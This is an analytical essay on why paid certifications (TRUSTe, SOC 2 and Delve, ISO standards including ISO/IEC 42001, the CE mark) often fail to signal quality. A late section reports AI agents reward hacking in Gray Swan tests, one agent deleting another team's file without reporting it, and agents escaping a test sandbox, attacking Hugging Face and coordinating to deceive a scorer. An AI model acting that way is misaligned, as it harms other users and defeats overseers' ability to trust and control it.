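Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and convinces visitors that any site displaying it is 95% likely to be honest. A site that visitors would otherwise rate at 60% gains far more from the seal than a famous retailer they already rate at 94%. Many little-known sites are honest, but a dishonest site is less likely to have a good name already, and it may also make more money from each visitor who trusts it. TRUSTe looked into complaints about Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared the company. A case brought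 by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

The TRUSTe seal failed Spence's condition that a signal must cost weak candidates more than strong ones. Dishonest sites paid about as much for it as honest ones and had more to gain. If every site had applied to a certifier that refused nobody, visitors would have learned nothing from the seal. But applying was voluntary and dishonest sites had more reason to apply, so the seal became a reason to trust a site less. A demanding examination has the opposite effect, because dishonest sites that expect to fail don't waste the fee.

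Dishonest sites had little reason to expect that they would fail TRUSTe's certification. TRUSTe reported revoking two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 onward, it received 3,416 complaints about members and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or undergo an on-site audit. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives a financial explanation, which is that certifiers earn a fee for each seal they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away.

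Edelman also reconstructed TRUSTe's past membership from archived copies of its website. In January 2000 it had 1,467 members, of which 1.8% were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were. The number of seals had grown by only 6%, while the share of bad holders had nearly doubled. (Both percentages are below the 5.4% in the table, probably because they include members too obscure to be among the popular sites.)

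The trend is less certain than the comparison in the table. Edelman had no measurements from earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. A dishonest member that closed in 2002 might never have been tested, which would make the early members look more honest than they were.

Visitors should eventually notice that a seal is worthless, and no site would then pay for it. Edelman suggests that visitors took so long to notice because some learn slowly and others never learn. The first members were reputable, and the trust they earned for the seal benefited the less scrupulous sites that joined later. One customer, Realty Tracker, reported that registrations rose after it displayed the seal, so the fee may have been worthwhile for the site even if visitors learned nothing from the seal.

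### The same business model with stricter checks

The other seal in the table belonged to BBBOnLine, an offshoot of the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about local businesses. It too charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. But applicants had to belong to their local bureau, have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints and comply with about three dozen privacy rules.

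Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 popular sites were untrustworthy. If its sites were untrustworthy as often as other sites, we would expect about seven, and would see three or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the seal identified better sites than average. It is much stronger evidence that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem, since at TRUSTe's rate about 15 of the sites would have been untrustworthy.

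BBBOnLine's privacy checks took time, so it built up a backlog of applications. It issued only 631 privacy certificates in all and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. BBB's reliability seal had some 50,000 holders, whom it examined less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal. The number of certificates can therefore matter, because a certifier that wants many customers may be unable or unwilling to examine each one properly.

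### The reviews TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe promised to recheck its members every year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over a complaint that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, described in FTC (2015), prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process.

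TRUSTe did not dispute that it had missed reviews, but it disputed how much this mattered. According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due. All the missed reviews were for clients with contracts longer than one year, and TRUSTe said it reviewed most of these clients every other year instead. If the 10% figure is right, TRUSTe had more than 10,000 reviews to do in that period and did most of them.

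Visitors could not tell which sites TRUSTe had failed to re-examine. Unlike an encryption certificate, which expires, a privacy seal looks the same whether the certifier last examined the site a month ago or two years ago.

### SOC 2, a report that buyers treat as a badge

Companies that sell software to other businesses usually have to show that they will keep their customers' data safe, and in the United States the standard proof is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011. An accountant examines a company's controls, such as restrictions on who can log in, and gives an opinion on whether they are well designed and work. A report may cover some or all of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of data processing. It does not cover how an AI model behaves, so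 some AI companies pair it with AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents.

AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that SOC 2 is not a certification. Two companies may have had very different examinations, so a customer has to read the report to find out what the accountant tested. Many customers don't read it, and Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand the report but look no further once they have it.

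A software company may need the report to close a sale, which gives it a reason to want one quickly. Dozens of technology firms now sell tools to speed up the process. Many of these tools are useful because they can collect evidence directly from a company's systems, so nobody has to send screenshots. But *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the report themselves, so some have built networks of small firms that can. In the article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained of template reports so alike that any five differed only in the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap providers, but the article appeared in February 2026, before anyone had publicly accused the best-known vendor.

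These networks can make an auditor's conflict of interest worse. An auditor who fails an ordinary client risks losing one fee, but if a vendor sent that client along with hundreds of others, the auditor risks losing them all. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants about contracts that make them financially dependent on a vendor or limit their freedom to set the scope and timing of their work.

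### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a San Francisco start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. It advertised that AI made the process fast. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build it, and investors valued it at $300 million.

In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was publicly accessible, and claimed that the reports were fraudulent. Some of the recipients compared notes and published their analysis under a pseudonym in March 2026. They alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, which the auditors signed without checking.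 According to the article, nearly all of Delve's customers in the previous six months had gone to the same two audit firms.

DeepDelver found the same sentence, about security software on staff computers, in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports (99.8%). A sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Several outlets reported more broadly that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, and some put the similarity at 99.8%. Shared wording alone is weak evidence of fraud, because companies with similar systems may reasonably describe them from the same template.

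Identical test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, for which the auditor must test how a company's controls worked over a period, often three months. All 259 stated that the company had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no lost customers during that period, so the auditor could not test the controls for those events. If nine in ten companies get through such a period without a significant change in key staff, the chance that 259 unconnected companies would all do so is less than one in a hundred billion. All 259 reports also listed cyber insurance as a control, but the result they gave for it was about security incidents.

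Some drafts contained the auditor's favourable opinion and the test results before the customer had described its systems. There were also reports for rows in the spreadsheet where someone had typed "sdf" or "g" as the company's name. These look like trials of an automatic report generator, and they suggest that Delve's software wrote the conclusions before an auditor could have reached any.

Real auditors could still have rejected or rewritten the drafts. DeepDelver compared several with the final versions and reported no difference except the auditor's digital signature. This is the least complete part of the evidence, because the article shows only a few of the comparisons and its writers are anonymous former customers with a grievance. They did publish the leaked files, so others can repeat the counts.

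The article also discloses how its lead author's own company dealt with Delve. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the company threatened to go to a competitor. The company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. It also said nothing when Delve's software told potential customers about protections that did not exist. Some of those customers filed the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack), which the company had never had, and it lost several sales as a result.

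On this account, the company that paid for the audit was only partly a victim. It wanted the report much more than the examination, and it complained once the report stopped winning sales. Buyers who asked a further question got much more out of the process than those who only checked that there was a report.

### Delve's denial, and what others have established

Kaushik told customers in December that the email contained "falsified claims", that the leaked documents were drafts and that their audit reports were valid. According to Analytics Drift, after the article appeared the company described itself as an automation platform and said that independent auditors issued the final reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said customers could choose their own auditors and that other companies widely used the firms in its network.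 Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

Much of this reply and the central allegation could both be true. For example, an independent firm may have signed every report without examining anything. Templates could explain identical descriptions and test procedures, but they don't explain identical findings well.

Delve quickly lost commercial support. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Several well-known customers announced that they were moving to rivals. Kocalar said the company would carry on, according to a news report reproduced by Infinity Compliance, and Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

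None of this is a finding of fraud. An investor may leave to protect its own reputation, and a company may offer new audits to reassure customers whether or not the old ones were sound. At the end of April, Pawlicki was still speaking of allegations. She condemned the practice in which a vendor drafts a standard report and an accountant signs it without having done any work, and she called such a report worthless. She also said that most SOC reports are done properly, though she gave no figures and the AICPA has an interest in that being true.

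In May 2026 the AICPA responded by alerting its peer reviewers to firms whose SOC 2 reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. These reviewers are accountants who check the work of other firms in the AICPA's programme once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says such work does not meet professional standards. The guidance does not name Delve, but the final reports would fail to meet those standards if they matched the leaked drafts.

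Reviewers had often looked at a single SOC 2 file. The AICPA now considers that insufficient where there are signs of trouble, and suggests comparing several, often about five. A template report can look sensible on its own, since many companies do have a quarter without a security incident. An ordinary customer has only one report, so they can't compare it with others to see that the auditor has written the same thing about every company.

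Peer review is still so slow that a firm signing 500 reports a year could issue 1,500 between reviews. Pawlicki also notes that some signatories may not be enrolled in peer review, or may not be licensed accountants, in which case they are breaking state law and reviewers will never see their work. The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating audit firms a badge, but customers would need to know how often the center refused one to judge what the badge meant.

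### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe and Delve's auditors had weak checks as well as clients who paid them, so neither case isolates the effect of the payment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that comes closer to doing so, in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required an annual environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

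The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing audit system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

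Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. If both figures describe the same plants, at least 88% of those breaking the limit had passed, and more than half of the plants that passed were breaking it. A favourable audit therefore gave the regulator almost no information.

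Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 6% under the new one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it could see their real emissions.

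The researchers introduced central payment, random assignment, a higher fee and repeated measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. If no one had repeated the measurements, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might still have invented readings instead of visiting the plant. The regulator could also punish plants, which gave honest reports a force that a privacy seal never had.

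### Too many seals, or the wrong paymaster

The number of certificates explains little of what went wrong in these cases. Fewer than one in 500 popular websites had TRUSTe's seal, and its members became less trustworthy over six years while their number hardly changed. In Gujarat, the law required the same audits of both groups of plants, so a drop in the number of audits cannot explain the fall in false reports. Limiting the number of certificates would not have prevented either failure.

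Payment by the certified company explains more, because it gave the certifiers a motive to be lenient. But BBBOnLine had the same motive and largely resisted it. Website certifiers that charge fees have also mostly kept to the rules since browser makers began expelling offenders. The motive does the most damage when nobody checks the certifier's work closely. TRUSTe could ignore thousands of complaints for years before the FTC acted, and an auditor who signed a template report had little to fear from a reviewer who opened one file every three years.

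The number of reports issued probably played a larger part in SOC 2 than in the other cases, though no one has measured it. Once most buyers demanded a report, many companies needed one whether or not they cared about security, and vendors competed to supply it cheaply. Saturation can lead to decoupling in this way, because when everyone must have a mark, some customers want only the mark and will look for the certifier who asks the fewest questions.

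An AI developer could still pay for its own audit under an arrangement like Gujarat's, as long as someone else chose the auditor and repeated some of the tests. Repeating the tests would be the difficult part, because the developer may have replaced the model before a second examiner arrives, whereas a technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again.

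## ISO certificates, from quality management to AI

Peer reviewers check an accountant's SOC 2 work once every three years. Certifiers that audit companies against ISO standards are supervised more closely and have far more customers. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental body in Geneva that publishes technical standards. Companies around the world hold well over a million certificates for its best-known standard, ISO 9001. In December 2023, ISO and a sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a similar standard for AI, and several leading AI companies already hold certificates for it.

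All of these are management-system certificates, which confirm that an organisation follows set procedures, not that its product has a given quality. ISO 9001 covers quality management. A certified valve factory must find out what its customers need, check its output, record faults and deal with their causes. It can still make valves that wear out in two years, if that is what it promised to supply. ISO 14001 covers environmental management. A certified plant must identify its environmental liabilities and record its pollution and waste, but the standard sets no limit on how much it may emit.

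### From application to renewal

ISO writes the standards but does not issue certificates. A company first decides which sites and activities the certificate will cover. This scope may be the whole company or a single department. The company then writes the procedures the standard requires, puts them into practice, and hires a certifier, usually a private firm.

The certifier audits the company in two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. If the valve factory's manual requires a monthly check of its gauges, they ask for some of the results. The company has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, and someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant it.

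A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors come back every year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a fuller audit to renew. Before the certificate expires, the certifier can suspend it, withdraw it or narrow its scope.

Accreditation is a higher body's check that the certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain the UK Accreditation Service does this, and most large economies have an equivalent. The assessors inspect the certifier's files and accompany its auditors on some visits. But accreditation is usually voluntary, so a company can buy an ISO certificate from a certifier that nobody has examined. A customer can tell only by looking for the accreditor's name.

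Even an accredited audit shows outsiders little of what happens inside the company. Delmas (2001), in *Stakeholders and Competitive Advantage*, argues that because ISO 14001 sets standards for processes, outsiders struggle to get credible information about the results. Delmas found that the competitive benefit firms perceived depended mostly on whether they had involved customers, distributors, neighbours and regulators in designing their environmental system. Those outsiders presumably knew what the certified system involved. Because the study measured firms' own perceptions, it is weak evidence of how customers behaved.

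### Counting the certificates

An annual survey counts the valid certificates that accredited certifiers report. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* gives totals of 1,474,118 for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001. At the end of 2016, the totals were 1,106,356 and 346,189 (ISO, 2017). In eight years, the number of ISO 9001 certificates grew by a third and the number of ISO 14001 certificates almost doubled.

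Year-to-year changes are much less reliable. The recorded number of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76% between 2023 and 2024, but Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, reports that China supplied no data for 2023, which made the world total fall by 33.8% that year. China returned to the survey in 2024 with 651,851 certificates, 44% of the total. Without them, the 2024 figure is 822,267, slightly below the 837,978 of 2023. ISO 14001 certificates appeared to rise by 125%, but fell by about 2% when China is excluded.

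China is the largest gap in the survey, but there have been others. Mesopartner notes that important certifiers in Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere did not take part in the survey for 2019. Some certifiers have also confused certificates with sites, although one certificate can cover many sites. The ISO 9001 certificates of 2024 covered 2.3 million sites. A sudden fall or rise in the survey's count is therefore poor evidence that companies have lost faith in a certificate or that certifiers have become lax.

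The totals don't show saturation either. American companies held 28,783 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, in a country with millions of businesses. But in trades where customers insist on the certificate, nearly every supplier may have one, even if few firms elsewhere do. To find out whether a certificate loses value as it spreads, researchers have to compare firms with their own competitors.

### The gain from being early

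Su, Dhanorkar and Linderman (2015), in *A competitive advantage from the implementation timing of ISO management standards*, made this comparison for ISO 14001. They studied 101 publicly traded manufacturers, in industries from paper to electronics, that all obtained the certificate between 1995 and 2007. They scored each firm by how many years ahead of its industry's average it was certified. The chip maker Xilinx, for instance, was certified in 2004 and its industry's average was 2001, so it scored minus three. They then used 645 annual observations to test whether the early firms made higher profits one and two years later.

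They conclude that early certification can raise profits, and that the gain was larger in industries with many competitors and in firms that already had a lot of experience with ISO 9001. They argue that the number of competitors matters because, in an industry with only a few large firms, each one watches the others and quickly copies them, so the leader's advantage disappears. In a crowded industry, rivals take longer to notice.

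The effect does not stand out in the raw data. Early certification had a correlation of 0.10 with return on assets two years later, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation. Its correlations with return on investment and return on sales were slightly negative. The conclusion therefore relies on statistical adjustments for factors including past profits, research spending and firm size. Some adjustment was necessary because larger firms tended to be certified earlier.

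Saturation would produce a temporary gain. But firms that had learned to put a management standard into practice through ISO 9001 got more out of the next one. This suggests that some of the gain came from running the factory better rather than from impressing customers, and that benefit need not disappear when competitors get certified too.

Research on ISO 9001 has produced mixed results. Su and colleagues cite three studies that found better performance, including one by Levine and Toffel, and three that found no significant effect. They also cite Benner and Veloso, who found benefits that shrank over time.

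Some of the favourable evidence is fairly strong. One analysis matched American firms that sought their first certificate in the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, with similar firms that did not. Three years after certification, the certified firms' financial performance had improved significantly more than that of their matches, regardless of how the researchers chose the matches. Managers who seek a certificate may also be improving the firm in other ways, which matching cannot rule out, but the result makes it unlikely that the certificates went to firms indiscriminately.

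Other researchers followed manufacturers as ISO 9000 became customary in their industries. Certified firms' sales kept rising, but their operational efficiency and their stock-market value relative to their assets declined. This might happen once a certificate becomes a condition of doing business. Certification would protect a firm's sales, because it would lose orders without it, but the firm would bear the cost of the paperwork without standing out from its rivals. Spence's uninformative diploma persisted for the same reason. However, much else was changing in manufacturing over the same years, so the spread of the certificate may not have caused the decline.

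### Procedures on paper and in practice

Pollution is a more direct test than profits. Researchers who compared plants with and without an ISO 14001 certificate found no significant difference in environmental performance overall, but certified plants that followed the standard closely did perform better than uncertified ones. Those that followed it loosely did not.

The standard seems to work, then, when plants use it. The certificate is less informative because plants that don't use the standard also hold it, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart. The same researchers call this gap between practice and certification "decoupling". The large differences in implementation between plants may also explain why earlier studies of ISO 14001 disagreed, since their results would have depended on how many plants in the sample had implemented the standard carefully.

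A certificate's value as evidence depends on how many certified plants follow their own procedures. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of uncertified plants meet a pollution target, as do 50% of certified plants that neglect their procedures and 70% of those that follow them. If three quarters of certified plants follow their procedures, 65% of certified plants will meet the target, and the certificate is useful evidence. If only a quarter do, 55% will meet it, and the certificate is weak evidence, even though the standard helps the plants that follow it as much as before.

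A small study could easily miss a real but modest benefit, so its finding of "no significant difference" would not rule one out. In this example, a study would need about 170 plants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 65% and 50%, and about 1,560 to have the same chance of detecting the gap between 55% and 50%.

This evidence does not show that the certificate got worse because it became common. To show that, researchers would have to measure how well plants implemented the standard when few were certified and again when many were. Later applicants plausibly cared less, since more of them were responding to a customer's demand, but comparing plants at one time cannot confirm this.

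### A certificate for managing AI

The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, follows the same pattern as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. A company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists specific controls. The company chooses which apply and records its choice in a "statement of applicability", so two certified companies may have adopted different controls.

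CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. A company can be listed even if its certificate covers only parts of its AI operations, as is the case for AWS, Google and Microsoft.

AWS has published the scope of its ISO 42001 certificate. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* names four services that the certificate covered when AWS announced it in November 2024. Amazon Textract extracts text from scanned documents, Amazon Transcribe turns speech into text, Amazon Q Business answers employees' questions about their company's files, and Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to AI models from several developers. A year later the auditors returned for the surveillance audit and reported nothing that AWS had to correct. Patil manages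 compliance programmes at AWS, so this is the company's own account, but it is specific enough for a customer to check whether the certificate covers a particular service.

It is unclear how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey covers 16 other standards but not this one. The certificate is probably rare among the many companies that use AI and common among the largest companies that sell it. If Su and colleagues are right about concentrated industries, AWS should have expected little benefit from being first. Only a few companies sell the most capable models or the computing power to run them, and they follow each other's announcements closely. Five other well-known companies have since joined AWS on CEPA's list, so a large customer can no longer use the certificate to choose between the main suppliers.

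Customers may still find the certificate useful when judging smaller suppliers. A bank that buys software from an unfamiliar start-up learns from it that an auditor found someone in charge of managing the start-up's AI risks and a process for handling complaints. But small companies are also the most likely to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, as CEPA points out. The lack of a certificate may therefore reflect a small budget as much as poor management.

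### Who checks the AI auditors

When AWS announced its certificate, no international standard set AI-specific rules for certifiers. Accreditors had general rules for anyone who audits management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), added rules for AI.

Several of its rules address weaknesses seen in SOC 2. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may not outsource certification work. Binding rules also set how much time an audit must take, which should make it harder for a certifier to compete by promising a certificate within days.

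The standard also requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of instruction that includes AI management audits. The team as a whole must understand the technology and the client's business. One year of AI-related work is not much experience for judging whether a leading developer has assessed its risks properly. For about two years after publication, a team leader may count earlier information-security audits in place of AI ones, which suggests that experienced AI auditors are scarce.

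Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client intends to withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and if it can't, the audit may not go ahead. The rule is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of a firm that earns nothing if it refuses. Two companies can get the same certificate after giving their auditors very different access, and a customer who sees only the certificate will not know.

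In January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first certifier that the UK Accreditation Service had accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Certifiers elsewhere had been accredited earlier, since AWS had described its certificate as accredited more than a year before. For British customers, the change meant that a national body had examined at least one certifier of AI management and could withdraw its approval.

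That threat is weaker than the one browser makers hold over website certifiers, because a company can find another certifier if its own loses accreditation. In the meantime, it still has a document with ISO/IEC 42001 printed on it. The company also still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and accreditors do not routinely repeat the audits.

### Certified companies and models that cheat

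AI customers care about how models behave, and an independent comparison of that behavior now exists. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

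Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one such case. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Certificate holder on CEPA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | OpenAI |
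| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Google Cloud |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Google Cloud |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Google Cloud |

The models that cheated least and most both come from companies on CEPA's list. The cheating rates of two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight. A buyer who knew only that a supplier had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not have predicted whether its agent would cheat in one run in a hundred or in most of them.

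The certificate carries some information in this small group. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and xAI, whose Grok 4.7 did second worst, is not on CEPA's list of certificate holders. But CEPA did not try to list every holder, and companies that already take safety seriously may be more willing to undergo an audit. A buyer can learn far more from the model's own test results than from its maker's certificate.

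Gray Swan's figures are uncertain. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario was run only five times, and that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best models could therefore rank differently if the test were repeated, but chance cannot explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

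None of these models has its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the certificate covers how an organisation manages certain activities. At most, a model falls within its scope as part of a service. Customers could easily misunderstand this with Bedrock, which offers Anthropic's Claude models, among others. AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, not how Anthropic trained Claude. For that, a customer would have to check the scope of Anthropic's own certificate. Google Cloud is the certificate holder on the list, while Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Whether the certificate is relevant to Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on which service a customer uses to access it.

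Even a model that was clearly within the scope could cheat in most runs without making the certificate false, because the standard sets no maximum rate of cheating. A developer might measure a high rate in a cheap, fast model, record it as a risk, decide that the model was still suitable for simple tasks, warn its customers and plan to improve the next version. An auditor could reasonably find that the developer had followed its procedures. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Good procedures should produce this kind of improvement, but it could have many other causes.

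An incident in July 2026 was closer to the certificate's subject. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Containing a test depends on management as well as on the model's behaviour. ISO/IEC requires an audit team to be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the responsible part of the management system. If OpenAI's testing is within the scope of its certificate, the next audit after July should show whether the certifier does this in practice.

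The same company had one of the year's most serious containment failures and, a few months later, the model with the lowest cheating rate. A careful customer would want both an audit of the company's procedures and a test of its models, because they measure different things.

### What readers take the certificate to mean

To prevent misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A company may say that it manages AI according to the standard, but it may not put a mark on a chatbot that suggests the chatbot itself is certified.

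Most customers will never see that statement, because they learn about the certificate from a press release or a row of badges on a website. Even informed writers can treat a certificate for procedures as a sign of safety. A CEPA article explains that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude, but also calls it one of the companies' "AI safety and security credentials" and "AI's first global trust mark", and concludes that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe".

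We do not know how many buyers draw the same conclusion, since nobody seems to have surveyed them as Google surveyed users about the padlock. For those who do, the certificate does not measure the property they care about, even if every holder has earned it. Issuing fewer certificates would not fix this. When AWS was the only large cloud company with a certificate, it was a better sign that AWS took managing AI seriously than it is now that its main competitors have one too. But it was no better as evidence of whether a model available through Bedrock would delete another team's files.

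To learn that, a customer needs a certificate for the product, based on tests of the model. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for this by letting a product certifier reuse the results of a management audit. The certifier would still have to choose the tests, set a pass mark and retest the model whenever the developer changed it.

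## The CE mark, from breast implants to the EU AI Act

The European Union has long had a compulsory mark for products rather than procedures. Manufacturers may not sell toys, lifts, pacemakers or other covered products in the EU without the letters CE. A manufacturer who applies them states that the product meets the EU's legal requirements for its type.

The CE mark can't help a buyer choose between products that are legally on sale, because all of them have it. Its purpose is to keep products without it off the market, and buyers benefit from that even if they don't look for the mark.

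In the example of the thousand AI systems, a buyer who picked at random would get an unsafe system 60% of the time. If a law admitted only those that pass the strict test, the buyer would get an unsafe one 8% of the time. Every system in this smaller market would carry the mark, so it would not help buyers choose between them, but requiring it would have removed most of the danger.

Failing a good product also has worse consequences when the mark is compulsory. The strict test fails 40 of the 400 safe systems. Their developers could still sell them without a certificate under a voluntary scheme, but not under a compulsory one.

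### Two ways to get the mark

For many products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself, signs a declaration that the product complies, and applies the CE mark. For riskier products, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has assessed and named to the European Commission. Notified bodies are usually private companies, and the manufacturer normally chooses and pays one.

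National Law Review's *European Court of Justice To Clarify Device Liability of Notified Bodies* (2015) describes notified bodies as granting the CE mark. Strictly, the notified body issues the certificate and the manufacturer applies the mark. The difference matters because the same mark appears on products that an outside body has examined and on products that only the manufacturer has examined.

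### The breast implants filled with industrial silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, which belong to the highest risk class of medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system, and the implants had the CE mark. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of medical-grade material. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP became insolvent, and in 2013 a French court convicted its founder of fraud.

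TÜV Rheinland's job was to audit PIP's quality system, the procedures the company used to control design and production. It announced its visits in advance and did not test finished implants or examine the company's purchase records. An auditor working this way learns mainly what the manufacturer chooses to show.

Every legal breast implant in Europe had the CE mark, so patients and surgeons could not use it to tell PIP's implants from sound ones. They relied on the notified body to keep bad implants off the market. Its one mistake affected hundreds of thousands of people, because a single approval covered everything PIP sold. A certifier's false-pass rate does not reflect this scale, because a product that nobody buys counts the same as one that sells in huge numbers.

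### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and removed after the discovery. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

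In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to fulfil their obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could remain valid.

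This gave notified bodies a perverse incentive not to read invoices, since reading them could uncover evidence that would trigger a duty to investigate.

The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation from them. DW reported that the Court had found TÜV Rheinland not liable, but the ruling did not go that far. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, correctly read the ruling as returning the question to the national courts.

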